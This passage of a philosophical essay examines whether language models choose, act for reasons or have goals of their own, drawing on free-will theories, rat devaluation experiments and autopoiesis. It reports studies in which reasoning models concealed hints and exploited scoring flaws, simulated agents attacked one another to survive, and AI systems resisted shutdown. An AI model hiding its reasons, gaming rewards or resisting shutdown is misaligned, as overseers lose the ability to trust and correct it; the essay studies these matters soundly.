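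The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Developers often restrict the draw with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two, and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no chance.

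Chance often matters less than this suggests. Once the text contains the timetable and the user's conditions, the token that begins "8:58" might score 9 and its nearest rival 2. At T = 1, its probability is then above 0.999. The facts that make the 8:58 the right train affect the scores before the random draw takes place.

The scores also differ from the values in Samuel's formula, where a high value meant that a position was good for the program. A high score in a language model means that a token is a likely continuation of the text. The model could give the most expensive train a high score if the text were a story about a careless clerk. So if the model evaluates the trains at all, it must do so in the calculations that produce the scores or in the text it writes before it names one.

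### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that nothing in this process amounts to choice. The claim is part of an argument about moral responsibility.

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", in which an action expresses a commitment that the agent can answer for. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.
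2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something for the thinker and not only for an observer. It also requires the capacity to regard an action as one's own. A person who makes a promise understands what she has committed herself to and can later recognise that she broke it.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility. Keshet does not require a free action to be unpredictable or uncaused. It has to come from someone who acts for reasons and owns what they do.
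4. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

Keshet's argument depends mostly on the claim about transformers. Keshet supports this claim partly by arguing that a model's words have only the meaning that people give them, which matters most for the view that machines are merely tools. Keshet also argues that randomness makes a model's answers indeterminate without making the model their author, even though producing different answers to the same prompt may look like choosing among alternatives.

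He is right, as the tossed coin shows. But his reply refutes only a bad argument for machine choice. A model that uses greedy decoding does not sample, and we would have just as much reason to ask whether it chooses.

Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some systems also generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one. He argues that this is still statistical selection, because the system picks by likelihood, consistency or an external score and never recognises a reason as a reason. He also says that training teaches a model to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in it, but this leaves out reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on outputs the model has sampled.

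Keshet's conclusion also rules out less than his title suggests. A two-year-old who takes the red cup and pushes away the blue one has chosen a cup, though nobody would treat her choice as a commitment. One could agree with Keshet that language models bear no moral responsibility and still think that they choose as the child does.

### Whether sampling leaves room for reasons

Keshet argues that reasons play no part in what a language model does, because everything it does can be accurately described in terms of scores and samples. The same argument would imply that people don't act for reasons, since everything they do can be accurately described in terms of nerve signals. But people do act for reasons, so the argument fails.

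List (2024) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we can describe any computer as electricity flowing through chips, as binary operations or as a running program, and that software engineers could not do without the higher-level descriptions. A correct lower-level description does not rule out a higher-level one, but it does not establish it either, so someone who thinks that a language model acts for reasons still has to produce evidence of it.

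Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of, so the evidence that counts is evidence about that role. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues on this basis that critics confuse what a model is trained to do with how it does it. The training objective is to predict the next token, but the best way to predict a text about trains may involve representing trains, prices and arrival times and working out what follows from them.

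Keshet replies to functionalism that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This only partly answers functionalists, who care about the causal roles of states inside the system, because two systems with identical outputs can differ in those roles. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that changing the internal activity of coding models changed the task that the models carried out. Their experiments provide evidence about causal roles that outputs alone do not. Keshet could still insist that no causal role is enough for meaning, but that would be a disagreement with functionalism as a whole, which facts about sampling would not help settle.

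Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if every event has a sufficient cause, offer a more practical test. Many of them follow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in asking whether an action came from a process that responds to reasons. Such a process would have led to a different action if there had been good enough reason for one. Suppose the user's meeting moves to the afternoon, so arriving before noon no longer matters. The 10:58 at 39 euros is now the best train, and a reasons-responsive agent would switch to it. It should also ignore changes that give it no reason to act differently, such as the timetable listing the trains in a new order.

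Keshet accepts this framework but argues that language models don't meet its conditions because statistical correlations govern what they do. That reason is insufficient, because a model could have learned from correlations in text to respond to deadlines and prices, much as people learn from experience. We can test whether it does so reliably by changing the deadlines and prices.

Sekatskaya claims that current reasoning models already show "weak" reasons-responsiveness. This requires only that there be some situation in which the system would respond to a sufficient reason to act differently. A thermostat arguably meets this condition, since warmth is a good reason to turn the heating off and the thermostat responds to it. The booking agent can respond to a wider range of reasons, and may deal sensibly with a strike, a broken leg or a sudden wish to travel with a dog, though nobody wrote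 a rule for any of these. Compatibilists usually also require that the agent regard its actions as its own, which belongs with the question of whether machines can reflect on their motives.

### List's conditions for free will

List does not require that extra capacity, so machines are more likely to meet his standard. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions, and that we should accept that it meets them when this is part of the best explanation of what it does.

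- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. For List, a belief can be any representation of how things are, and a desire any representation of a state to bring about.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A language model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs and so may not be an intentional agent. List replies that an accurate internal map of the world would help a model predict text, so training may well produce one. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he treats this as largely an empirical matter.

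Alternative possibilities look harder to find in a computer. If we know the exact state of the machine, including the numbers its random draws will use, only one next output is possible. List replies that several actions are possible given only a higher-level description of the machine. "It wants a cheap ticket and believes that there are three trains" is true of a vast number of exact states. In some of these the machine goes on to buy a ticket for the 8:58, and in others it may ask the user a question. List thinks the higher level is the one that matters, for people as well as machines.

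Critics can object that such possibilities are easy to find. A description of the weather that leaves out enough detail also allows for both rain and sunshine tomorrow, but the weather has no free will. List can reply that the weather fails his other two conditions. A philosopher who thinks that freedom requires a genuinely open future will be less satisfied, since on List's account the future may be open only relative to a description that leaves things out.

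Causal control is the easiest of the three to test. List says that an intention controls an action if the person would not have acted without the intention and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. For example, if he had not intended to vote yes in a committee, he would not have raised his arm. For the booking agent, we would look for an internal state that represents the noon deadline, alter it, and see whether the agent books a different train.

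List adds a restriction that excludes simple devices. A chess computer seems to consider its moves and choose the best, but we can also describe it as a fixed rule that assigns one next position to every position on the board. This second description works equally well without mentioning choice, so he does not attribute free will to the chess computer or, for a similar reason, to the thermostat. He would attribute it to an AI system too complex for anyone to explain in practice without referring to goals and choices.

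This makes free will depend on what we are able to explain. If researchers understood a large model well enough to predict it without mentioning goals, it seems strange that the model should lose its free will. List partly answers this by allowing that a good explanation may only indicate a capacity that exists anyway, as a driving licence indicates the ability to drive. But then a chess computer might have the capacity too, even if we don't need to mention it to explain the computer's moves.

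### Dietrich's denial that anyone chooses

Eric Dietrich reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar picture of the mind. In *Computationalism* (1990), he argues that if all cognition consists in computing functions, neither computers nor human beings make decisions in the ordinary sense.

Dietrich's example is his own decision to work on the paper instead of watching football on television. On the ordinary view, he compares the two, sees that his duties outweigh his wish for fun, and must then exercise his will to start work. On the computational view, his mind runs a procedure: if duties outweigh the desire for fun, work on the paper; otherwise, watch football. Once the comparison favours duty, the work begins automatically. Dietrich concludes that humans "do not choose, they merely compute," because there is nothing left for the will to do.

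He realised that hard decisions do not feel automatic, and he sketched an explanation. The goal of watching football might lower the importance of his duties each time they came out ahead in the comparison, while the goal of writing raised it again each time they fell behind. The procedure would then loop. After about a million rounds, some emergency system might interrupt it and, in the worst case, flip a coin. He suggested that, from the inside, this would seem like agonising over a decision and then making it by force of will.

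Dietrich claims only to show what would follow if cognition were computation. His conclusion also depends on his definition of deciding, which requires an act of will after the reasons have been weighed. Someone who thinks, as Moor did, that deciding is weighing the reasons and acting on the result can accept the whole story about paper and football and still say that Dietrich decided to write. Dietrich expected this response, and suspected that people would not accept any scientifically respectable notion of the will as the real thing.

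Dietrich and Weizenbaum both assume that real choice would have to be something more than computation. Weizenbaum thought that people have this extra something, and Dietrich thought that nobody does if computationalism is true. List and Moor reject the assumption. All four could agree on how any particular program works, so examining more programs will not settle this part of the dispute, though it can show which systems select an option because of the outcome they expect.

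### Selecting by looking ahead

Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish two ways of selecting an action. A model-free learner, such as DQN, stores only a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. A model-based learner also stores what each action leads to, so it can work out the likely results of its options before taking any of them, a process called forward search.

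Suppose pressing the left lever delivers food pellets, worth 10 to the learner, and pressing the right lever delivers sugar water, worth 5. After training, both kinds of learner press left. The value of the pellets then drops to 2.

The model-based learner looks up what each lever delivers and what that is now worth. It calculates 2 for left and 5 for right, so it presses right on its first try. The model-free learner still has 10 stored for the left lever, so it presses left. If it moves its stored value halfway towards each new reward, the value falls to 6 after one press, which is still more than 5, and to 4 after the second, when it switches to the right lever. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* describes the ability to adapt to new goals without trial and error as the main advantage of an internal model.

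Psychologists' tests of goal-directedness in rats use nearly the same set-up. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* describes a typical procedure. The rats have learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. On the first test day, the experimenters let them have their fill of one reward for an hour. They then put each rat in a box with both levers for ten minutes and count the presses. The next day they repeat the test with the other reward.

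During the ten minutes neither lever delivers anything. If the left lever still delivered pellets, a rat might press it less just because it had eaten one and found that it no longer wanted any. Without rewards, it has to combine what it already knows about the levers with what it now wants. The experimenters subtract the presses on the lever for the unwanted reward from those on the other lever, then divide the difference by the total presses. A rat that made 10 and 30 presses respectively would score (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5, and equal pressing would give 0.

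Rats often pass this test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, three groups of rats given different drug treatments all pressed less on the lever for the reward they had just had their fill of. An effect this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001), and it did not differ significantly between the groups.

However, they do not always pass. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) made rats wait for a lever to appear and then press it five times for a reward. The lever's appearance was a signal that encouraged them to press from habit. The same animal can evidently select an action by its expected outcome in one situation and by habit in another, as people do.

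In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of the environment for forward search go further and are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. The second claim is appealing because the model-based learner presses right because pressing right brings sugar water and sugar water is now worth more to it. This has the same structure as Davidson's primary reason, with a representation of what the action leads to in place of the belief and a value in place of the desire. Both help to cause the press, and changing either one can change it.

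Samuel's program seems to come close to Butlin's standard, because it learned from playing and looked ahead before it moved. The chess computer to which List denies free will also looks ahead. List's reason was that a fixed rule from one position to the next would describe it equally well, but the devaluation test casts doubt on this. Suppose we change checkers so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins, and change how the program scores positions to match. A program that searches ahead will start giving pieces away on its next move, so a list of its past moves would predict the wrong ones. List partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that we may not have eliminated choice if we need the program's objective to write down the rule.

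*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni 2026) gives looking ahead an even larger role. It proposes that the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to form counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. A rat that presses from habit is still an agent, because it only has to have this ability, not to use it. A purely model-free learner seems not to be one, although Butlin counts it as a minimal agent. The bacterium would also fail unless its chemistry counts as a model of what would happen if it swam the other way. The proposal captures something important about choosing, but it looks too demanding as an account of agency in general.

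It is less clear whether language models look ahead in this sense. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) include among their dimensions of agency the capacities to assign expected values to the available behaviours and to select on that basis. They think language models can support simulation in response to "What if?" questions, but that this approximation to counterfactual reasoning remains "relatively shallow". A booking agent may write that the 7:58 would arrive on time but cost too much, and that the 8:58 would meet both conditions. The model might have selected a train before it wrote any of this, even though the text reads like a forward search.

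### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

The text a reasoning model writes can affect its answer. In a long multiplication, for instance, the model may depend on the partial results it has already written down. But a written reason, like Larry's cream soda, can also play no part in causing what it explains.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They then took the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so the reasoning usually left out what had evidently changed the answer.

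The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. Both models tested with hints date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by writing a good reason and not acting on it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when it had to measure blocks for a tower.

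These results are evidence against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of why it selected an option, but they do not show that it had no reason. A professor's opinion is a good reason to change one's answer, and in the experiment it did change the model's answer, although the model's written reasoning failed to report this. People's reports fail in the same way. Moor remarked that companies spend a great deal on research to discover influences that shoppers do not notice. It would be unfair to conclude from incomplete explanations that machines never act for reasons without concluding the same about people.

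If the written steps are not always where the selection happens, it may happen in the calculations behind them. Sekatskaya cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on Anthropic's Claude models, which by her account have an internal workspace that handles complex problems in several steps before any text appears. She concludes that processes like human deliberation determine what the models write, but the evidence she describes seems too weak to establish this. Activity that comes before an answer and helps to cause it might be a comparison of options or an early version of the answer. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with a test based on the rat experiments. They would find the internal state that represents how good one option is, lower that value without changing anything else, and see whether the model selects the other option.

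## Self-maintenance and the source of an agent's goals

Some biologists and philosophers argue that an organism has goals of its own because it has to keep itself in existence, whereas a machine has only the goals someone gave it. They think this difference settles whether machines are agents. The rats that pressed less for food pellets after eating their fill had their own reason to stop, because they were no longer hungry and hunger is tied to what a rat's body needs to stay alive. A booking agent also changes what it does when the user raises the price limit, but nothing happens to the agent if the ticket turns out to be expensive.

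### Why things can be good or bad for an organism

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making". It means that a living system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) describes how a single cell does this through processes that depend on one another. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires stable chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell keeps those conditions stable by moving nutrients in and waste out through its membrane, which consists of fats and proteins that the metabolism made.

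A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting fresh wax and drawing in air, but it does not build its own wick. Jaeger thinks organisms go further because they use energy to build the structures that direct its flow, such as enzymes and membranes.

A cell can't stop maintaining itself for long, because its parts break down and only its own activity replaces them. Philosophers call this precariousness. A bacterium that stops feeding or repairing itself will eventually fall apart, whereas a stone can last a million years without doing anything.

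Precariousness is one explanation of how anything can be good or bad for a system. A cell can fail to recover from a shock and die, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Sugar is therefore good for many bacteria and poison is bad for them, whether or not anyone judges them so. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

However, an organism can need something without having the goal of getting it. A newborn kitten needs warmth, but its mother often provides it. For an organism to count as an agent, the theory also requires that it do something about its needs.

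### How a bacterium finds sugar

The standard example is *E. coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It finds its way to sugar like this:

1. Receptor proteins on its surface detect sugar in the surrounding water.
2. The cell compares the current level with the level a few seconds ago. Slow chemical changes in the receptors serve as a brief memory.
3. While its motors turn one way, its flagella (long, whip-like filaments) form a bundle and push it forward in a fairly straight line. Such a run lasts about a second.
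4. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart. The cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up pointing in a new, more or less random direction.
5. If the sugar level has been rising, the cell waits longer before it tumbles. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it.
6. The cell absorbs sugar and breaks it down. This provides energy for the motors and material for new receptors, flagella and membrane.

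The bacterium reaches the sugar without steering towards it, because its runs last longer when they happen to head that way. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. After ten runs in each direction, it is 10 × 0.5 × 20 = 100 micrometres closer, about fifty times its own length.

The last step has no equivalent in a thermostat, because a warm room does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. But swimming is less closely tied to feeding than the example suggests. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. The bacterium responds to certain molecules whether or not they benefit it, although this response normally helps it survive.

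### The three conditions of 2009

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions that they consider necessary for agency and jointly sufficient.

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A gas in a container fails, because only the container holds it together.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. The kitten fails while its mother is warming it.
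- Normativity: the system regulates what it does according to goals or norms that it generates itself. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease fails, because the movement comes from the person's own body but serves no goal of theirs.

The individuality condition offers an answer to Abel and colleagues' later argument that an agent's boundary depends on an observer's choice. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore draw the boundary according to which processes depend on each other. A process belongs to the system if other processes in the system sustain it and it helps sustain others. By this test, the stick a person uses to feel her way is presumably part of her environment, since it would last just as well without her. Abel and colleagues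 could reply that someone still has to decide how much dependence is enough. That is true, but the bacterium's membrane is a much less arbitrary boundary than a line drawn around the last few layers of a neural network.

Interactional asymmetry turned out to be hard to define. We might say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses very little energy of its own and is still acting. We might instead look for the side whose changes come first and predict the other's. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in nearly the same way for all but a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

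dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, as when a falling body and the air push against each other. In the third, the agent changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited time T. The diver did this when her muscles took her from standing on rock to falling through air, but the person who slipped did not.

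They admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a change in the conditions or as just another variable. So this part of the definition still depends on an observer.

### Applying the conditions to machines

The table applies the three conditions to a bacterium and three machines. Barandiaran and colleagues classify the bacterium as an agent, and the entries for the language-model agent follow Barandiaran and Almendros. The entries for the other two machines come from applying the definition.

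| | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes: it changes how its flagella turn | Yes: its survival depends on what it does |
| Thermostat | No: a manufacturer made it, and it lasts without doing anything | Weak: it switches a heater on and off | No: someone else sets the temperature |
| Self-charging robot vacuum | No, for the same reason | Stronger: it steers and finds its charger | No, although a low battery resembles hunger |
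| Language-model agent | No: people and other machines build and maintain it | Partial, and stronger with memory and tools | No: its training and its users supply the goals |

The robot vacuum seems the most like an organism because it stops cleaning to recharge when its battery runs low, much as an animal stops what it is doing to eat. But the vacuum needs electricity only to operate, not to stay in one piece. If it gets stuck under a sofa and the battery runs out, its owner can charge it a month later and it will work as before. Charging the battery also doesn't replace a worn brush.

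Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the individual would be in a language model. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of mathematical operations that processes it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. None of these produces or maintains itself. The model also fails the normativity condition because its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it, and nothing in the model is at risk if it answers badly. Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people wrote its training texts for their own purposes, but Barandiaran and Almendros think nothing matters to the model itself.

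They support this by saying that a language model never detects its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. This point has become weaker, since models that reason at length now often correct themselves partway through an answer. The rest of the argument is unaffected, because a model could be very good at finding mistakes without having anything to lose by making them.

The third condition, interactional asymmetry, is the one that better engineering can change. A plain chatbot responds to a prompt and then stops. Memory, planning, self-checking, tools and cooperation with other models make the system's next step depend more on what it did earlier. Barandiaran and Almendros say such systems can partly escape being merely reactive by "rewriting the landscape they roll through".

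Suppose someone asks an agent to maintain a piece of software and then leaves the agent alone for a week. By the fourth day, most of the text it is working from is its own notes and the results of tests it decided to run. The user's request started the work but no longer explains much about why the agent opened one file and not another. It would be odd to call such a system passive. But this work does not help it meet the other two conditions. If the agent stopped on the fourth day, its notes and the model's weights would not change.

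### Jaeger's argument about the source of goals

Jaeger thinks that no system of this kind can become an agent. His argument has four steps.

1. An agent must be able to set its own goals.
2. An organism's most basic goal is to continue existing. This goal comes from the way the organism manufactures itself, and nobody assigned it.
3. An algorithm gets its objective, its data and the computing environment in which it runs from people.
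4. An algorithm therefore pursues other people's goals and is not an agent.

He anticipates the objection that no programmer tells a language model what to do in any detail. He replies that its developers still gave it a task, even if it is one as general as finding patterns in a huge body of text to complete sentences. He thinks larger models wouldn't change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size.

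In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) come to a similar conclusion. They stress that organisms are precarious and make their own material. They also stress that every organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can start wherever conditions allow. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) agree that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because their objectives are pre-programmed, but do not rule it out for future systems.

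One problem for Jaeger is that organisms' goals also have a source. *E. coli* swims towards sugar because bacteria that did so left more descendants. *Biological agency* (2024) criticises the use of agency as an explanation in biology and argues that feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection better explain apparently self-directed behaviour. Jaeger accepts that goal-directed behaviour often results from selection, so he needs to explain why a programmer counts as an outside source of goals but selection doesn't.

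Jaeger could say that a programmer has purposes to pass on and selection has none, but then whether a system's goals are its own would depend on whether it had a designer, which seems wrong. Suppose biologists assembled a new bacterium from simple chemicals because they wanted something that eats spilled oil. It would feed, repair itself and divide like any other bacterium, and it would die if it found no oil. Oil would be good for it in the same way that sugar is good for *E. coli*, even though someone designed it to eat oil. Jaeger might well agree, since he predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. His argument is therefore more convincing if it is about what a goal does for the system now rather than where the goal came from.

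Self-sacrifice is a problem even for this version. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of its body. Jaeger answers that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit their offspring, relatives or other members of their species. This explains how the behaviour evolved, but it does not connect the behaviour to the bee's self-maintenance, because nothing in the bee's own metabolism makes stinging good for it. Either stinging is not the bee's own goal, or an organism can have goals of its own that do not come from keeping itself alive.

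Training can also give machines goals that nobody specified. One example may be the language model that sometimes fetched a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' mazes. Jaeger would presumably say that this still follows from the general task its developers gave it. But a general objective does not determine which particular goals a system will acquire. For example, natural selection favoured leaving descendants, and human beings ended up wanting to climb mountains and write operas.

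The claim that a machine's goals come from outside can therefore mean two things. It can mean that someone chose the goals, which is not true of the useless key. It can also mean that the goals do nothing to keep the machine in existence, which is true of the key but also seems true of the bee's sting. So Jaeger has identified a real difference between organisms and current machines, but he has not shown that only self-maintaining systems can have goals of their own.

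### Agency without metabolism

Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, assesses a closely related claim, that robots cannot be agents because agency requires metabolism. She thinks the claim draws attention to important differences between organisms and existing robots but is "too strong". It rests on an inference from agency as we know it to what agency could be, and she finds no empirical or conceptual justification for that inference. Before there were aircraft, everything capable of powered flight flapped its wings, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that powered flight requires flapping. The comparison shows that a survey of living agents cannot rule out robot agents, though it does not show that any robot is an agent.

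Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium as their main example, but they say that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that their three conditions do not mention being alive. They require a network of processes that sustain one another, but the processes need not be chemical, so an agent does not need a metabolism.

On the "sensorimotor" account, habits are the most important alternative to bodily survival as a source of an agent's goals. A person who walks every evening strengthens the habit each time, and the habit fades if she stops for long enough. Habits also support each other, since the walk may help her sleep and sleeping well may help her get up early to write. A person can therefore act to preserve a way of life as well as a body. This explains a parent who runs into a burning house to save a child better than an account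 based on survival does, because she may be acting from commitments that matter more to her than staying alive.

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) explain how behaviour could become partly separate from metabolism. In the simplest organisms, moving and rebuilding the body are aspects of the same chemical organisation. As some groups of animals grew larger and came to rely on movement, they developed a specialised system to control it. Metabolism still builds and maintains that system, but the system's activity follows different principles.

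A language model with frozen weights has no habits in this sense, because using a pattern does not strengthen it. But something similar can occur if the model writes its own memory. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, show an agent's notes from three successive steps in a simulated world. All three begin with nearly the same sentences about observing or assessing the environment and finding several energy sources, and the agent's next note is much like them. Each note probably makes another like it more likely, so the pattern keeps itself going. But the agent does nothing to protect the pattern, which would probably disappear if someone cleared the memory. A robot that kept learning throughout its life would be a better candidate, because its habits could compete and some would disappear if it did not act on them.

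Another approach is to make machines that have to maintain themselves. Looking for energy is not enough, as the robot vacuum shows, and neither is self-copying. Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents because a virus reproduces only by using a host cell's machinery. A computer program that copies itself depends on someone else's computer in much the same way.

Computer scientists have known since John von Neumann's work that simulated systems can reproduce themselves. Jaeger accepts this but doubts that a simulation could capture everything a living system can do. A simulated cell makes only simulated parts, while technicians maintain the computer it runs on. A better candidate would be a group of robots that collected energy and raw materials and built their own replacement motors and chips. If they would break down without this work, they would seem to satisfy the 2009 definition.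 Soto and Sonnenschein would probably still disagree, because they think agency is inseparable from the materials organisms are made of.

Masumori and Ikegami make the less ambitious suggestion that AI systems could develop in conditions where those that fit in with human society gain access to resources and so last longer. For example, a language-model agent might have to earn money to rent its computer, and its provider might delete it if it could not pay. Such an agent would have to act to continue existing. But the threat to its existence would depend on the provider enforcing this rule. If the provider forgot to, the agent's files would remain intact, whereas a starving bacterium dies without anyone enforcing anything.

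### Survival behaviour in simulated agents

Some language-model agents already behave as if they wanted to survive. Masumori and Ikegami studied this by placing language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid adapted from Sugarscape, a well-known simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put, and 150 to produce an offspring. It gained 50 by finding a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared from the grid. Agents could see only nearby squares and remembered notes from the last three steps, but they could send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

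When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. But at every step each agent received a list of only six moves, and reproducing was one of them. Even an agent that chose at random would have reproduced about one time in six when it had enough energy.

A second experiment tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a harsher situation. Two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent sent its neighbour an apology before attacking it. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

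The researchers then added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

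In a third experiment, the researchers told agents to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied in every trial, and GPT-4o-mini complied in half. When the route led through poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3%, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial.

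Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a conflict between survival and obedience, but turning back could instead have been a sensible response to an impossible task. In the poison condition, the three models that always complied got less than half as far north on average as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that refused to enter may have given up nothing it could have achieved.

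A more general difficulty is that the models learned from human writing. People have written a great deal about hunger, danger and fights over scarce food, and a model that has learned to continue such texts will tend to produce characters who want to live. The instructions encouraged this. They included the words "die" and "kill", the status report listed each agent's parent and descendants, and agents were asked at every step to describe their thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from survival-oriented reasoning in human texts. They sometimes call it a genuine survival instinct, but they also leave open whether the models have formed goals or are only matching patterns.

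They regard the effect of the game sentence as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression was not just strategic play. But imitation would produce the same effect, because characters in stories about games behave differently from starving characters. They also replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and found similar behaviour, which shows that the word "kill" was not essential. However, the agents still read that they would die without energy.

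A better test would keep the same rules but not describe them in terms of life and death. The researchers could call energy "the counter", say nothing about death, and let agents learn from experience that those whose counter reaches zero take no further turns. If the agents learned to protect the counter even when it interfered with their task, imitation would be a less convincing explanation.

Even if the behaviour began as imitation, it could still involve a goal. Children pick up many of their goals by imitating other people, and we don't conclude that those goals are unreal. An imitated drive to survive could be just as dangerous as any other. But imitation does undermine the comparison with organisms. A bacterium that finds food is preserving itself, whereas the agent was protecting a character in a simulated world. When an agent in the simulation died, nothing happened to the model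 running it. If the same model was running both agents, as seems likely, the killer and its victim even had the same weights.

Researchers have reported AI systems resisting attempts to shut them down. The systems may be imitating the many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Another possible explanation is that a system usually cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it does not value its own existence. Researchers could test whether a system values survival for its own sake by giving it a task that it can complete only by allowing itself to be shut down. A system that cared only about the task should allow the shutdown.

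## What a body adds to action

A system can have a body without maintaining it. A robot vacuum, for example, has wheels, a motor and sensors, but does nothing to keep itself in existence. Many philosophers think that having a body matters to action in its own right, but they use "embodiment" to mean different things, including the following.

- Physical effects: the system changes things around it, as a robot arm does when it lifts a cup.
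- Feedback: the system senses the results of its own movements. Someone who lifts a cup feels its weight and sees it rise.
- Integration: the processes that control the body also build it, as in a living cell.
- A felt body: the system has experiences of its body, such as an aching arm.

Physical effects alone are little evidence of agency, since a falling rock has them too. Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'* that agents need a "sense of embodiment", and her reasons mostly concern feedback. Jaeger bases his argument on integration, which he finds in organisms but not in computers. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models lack both a body that senses and moves and a "living and lived body", so their argument draws on everything on the list.

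### Doing something and having it happen

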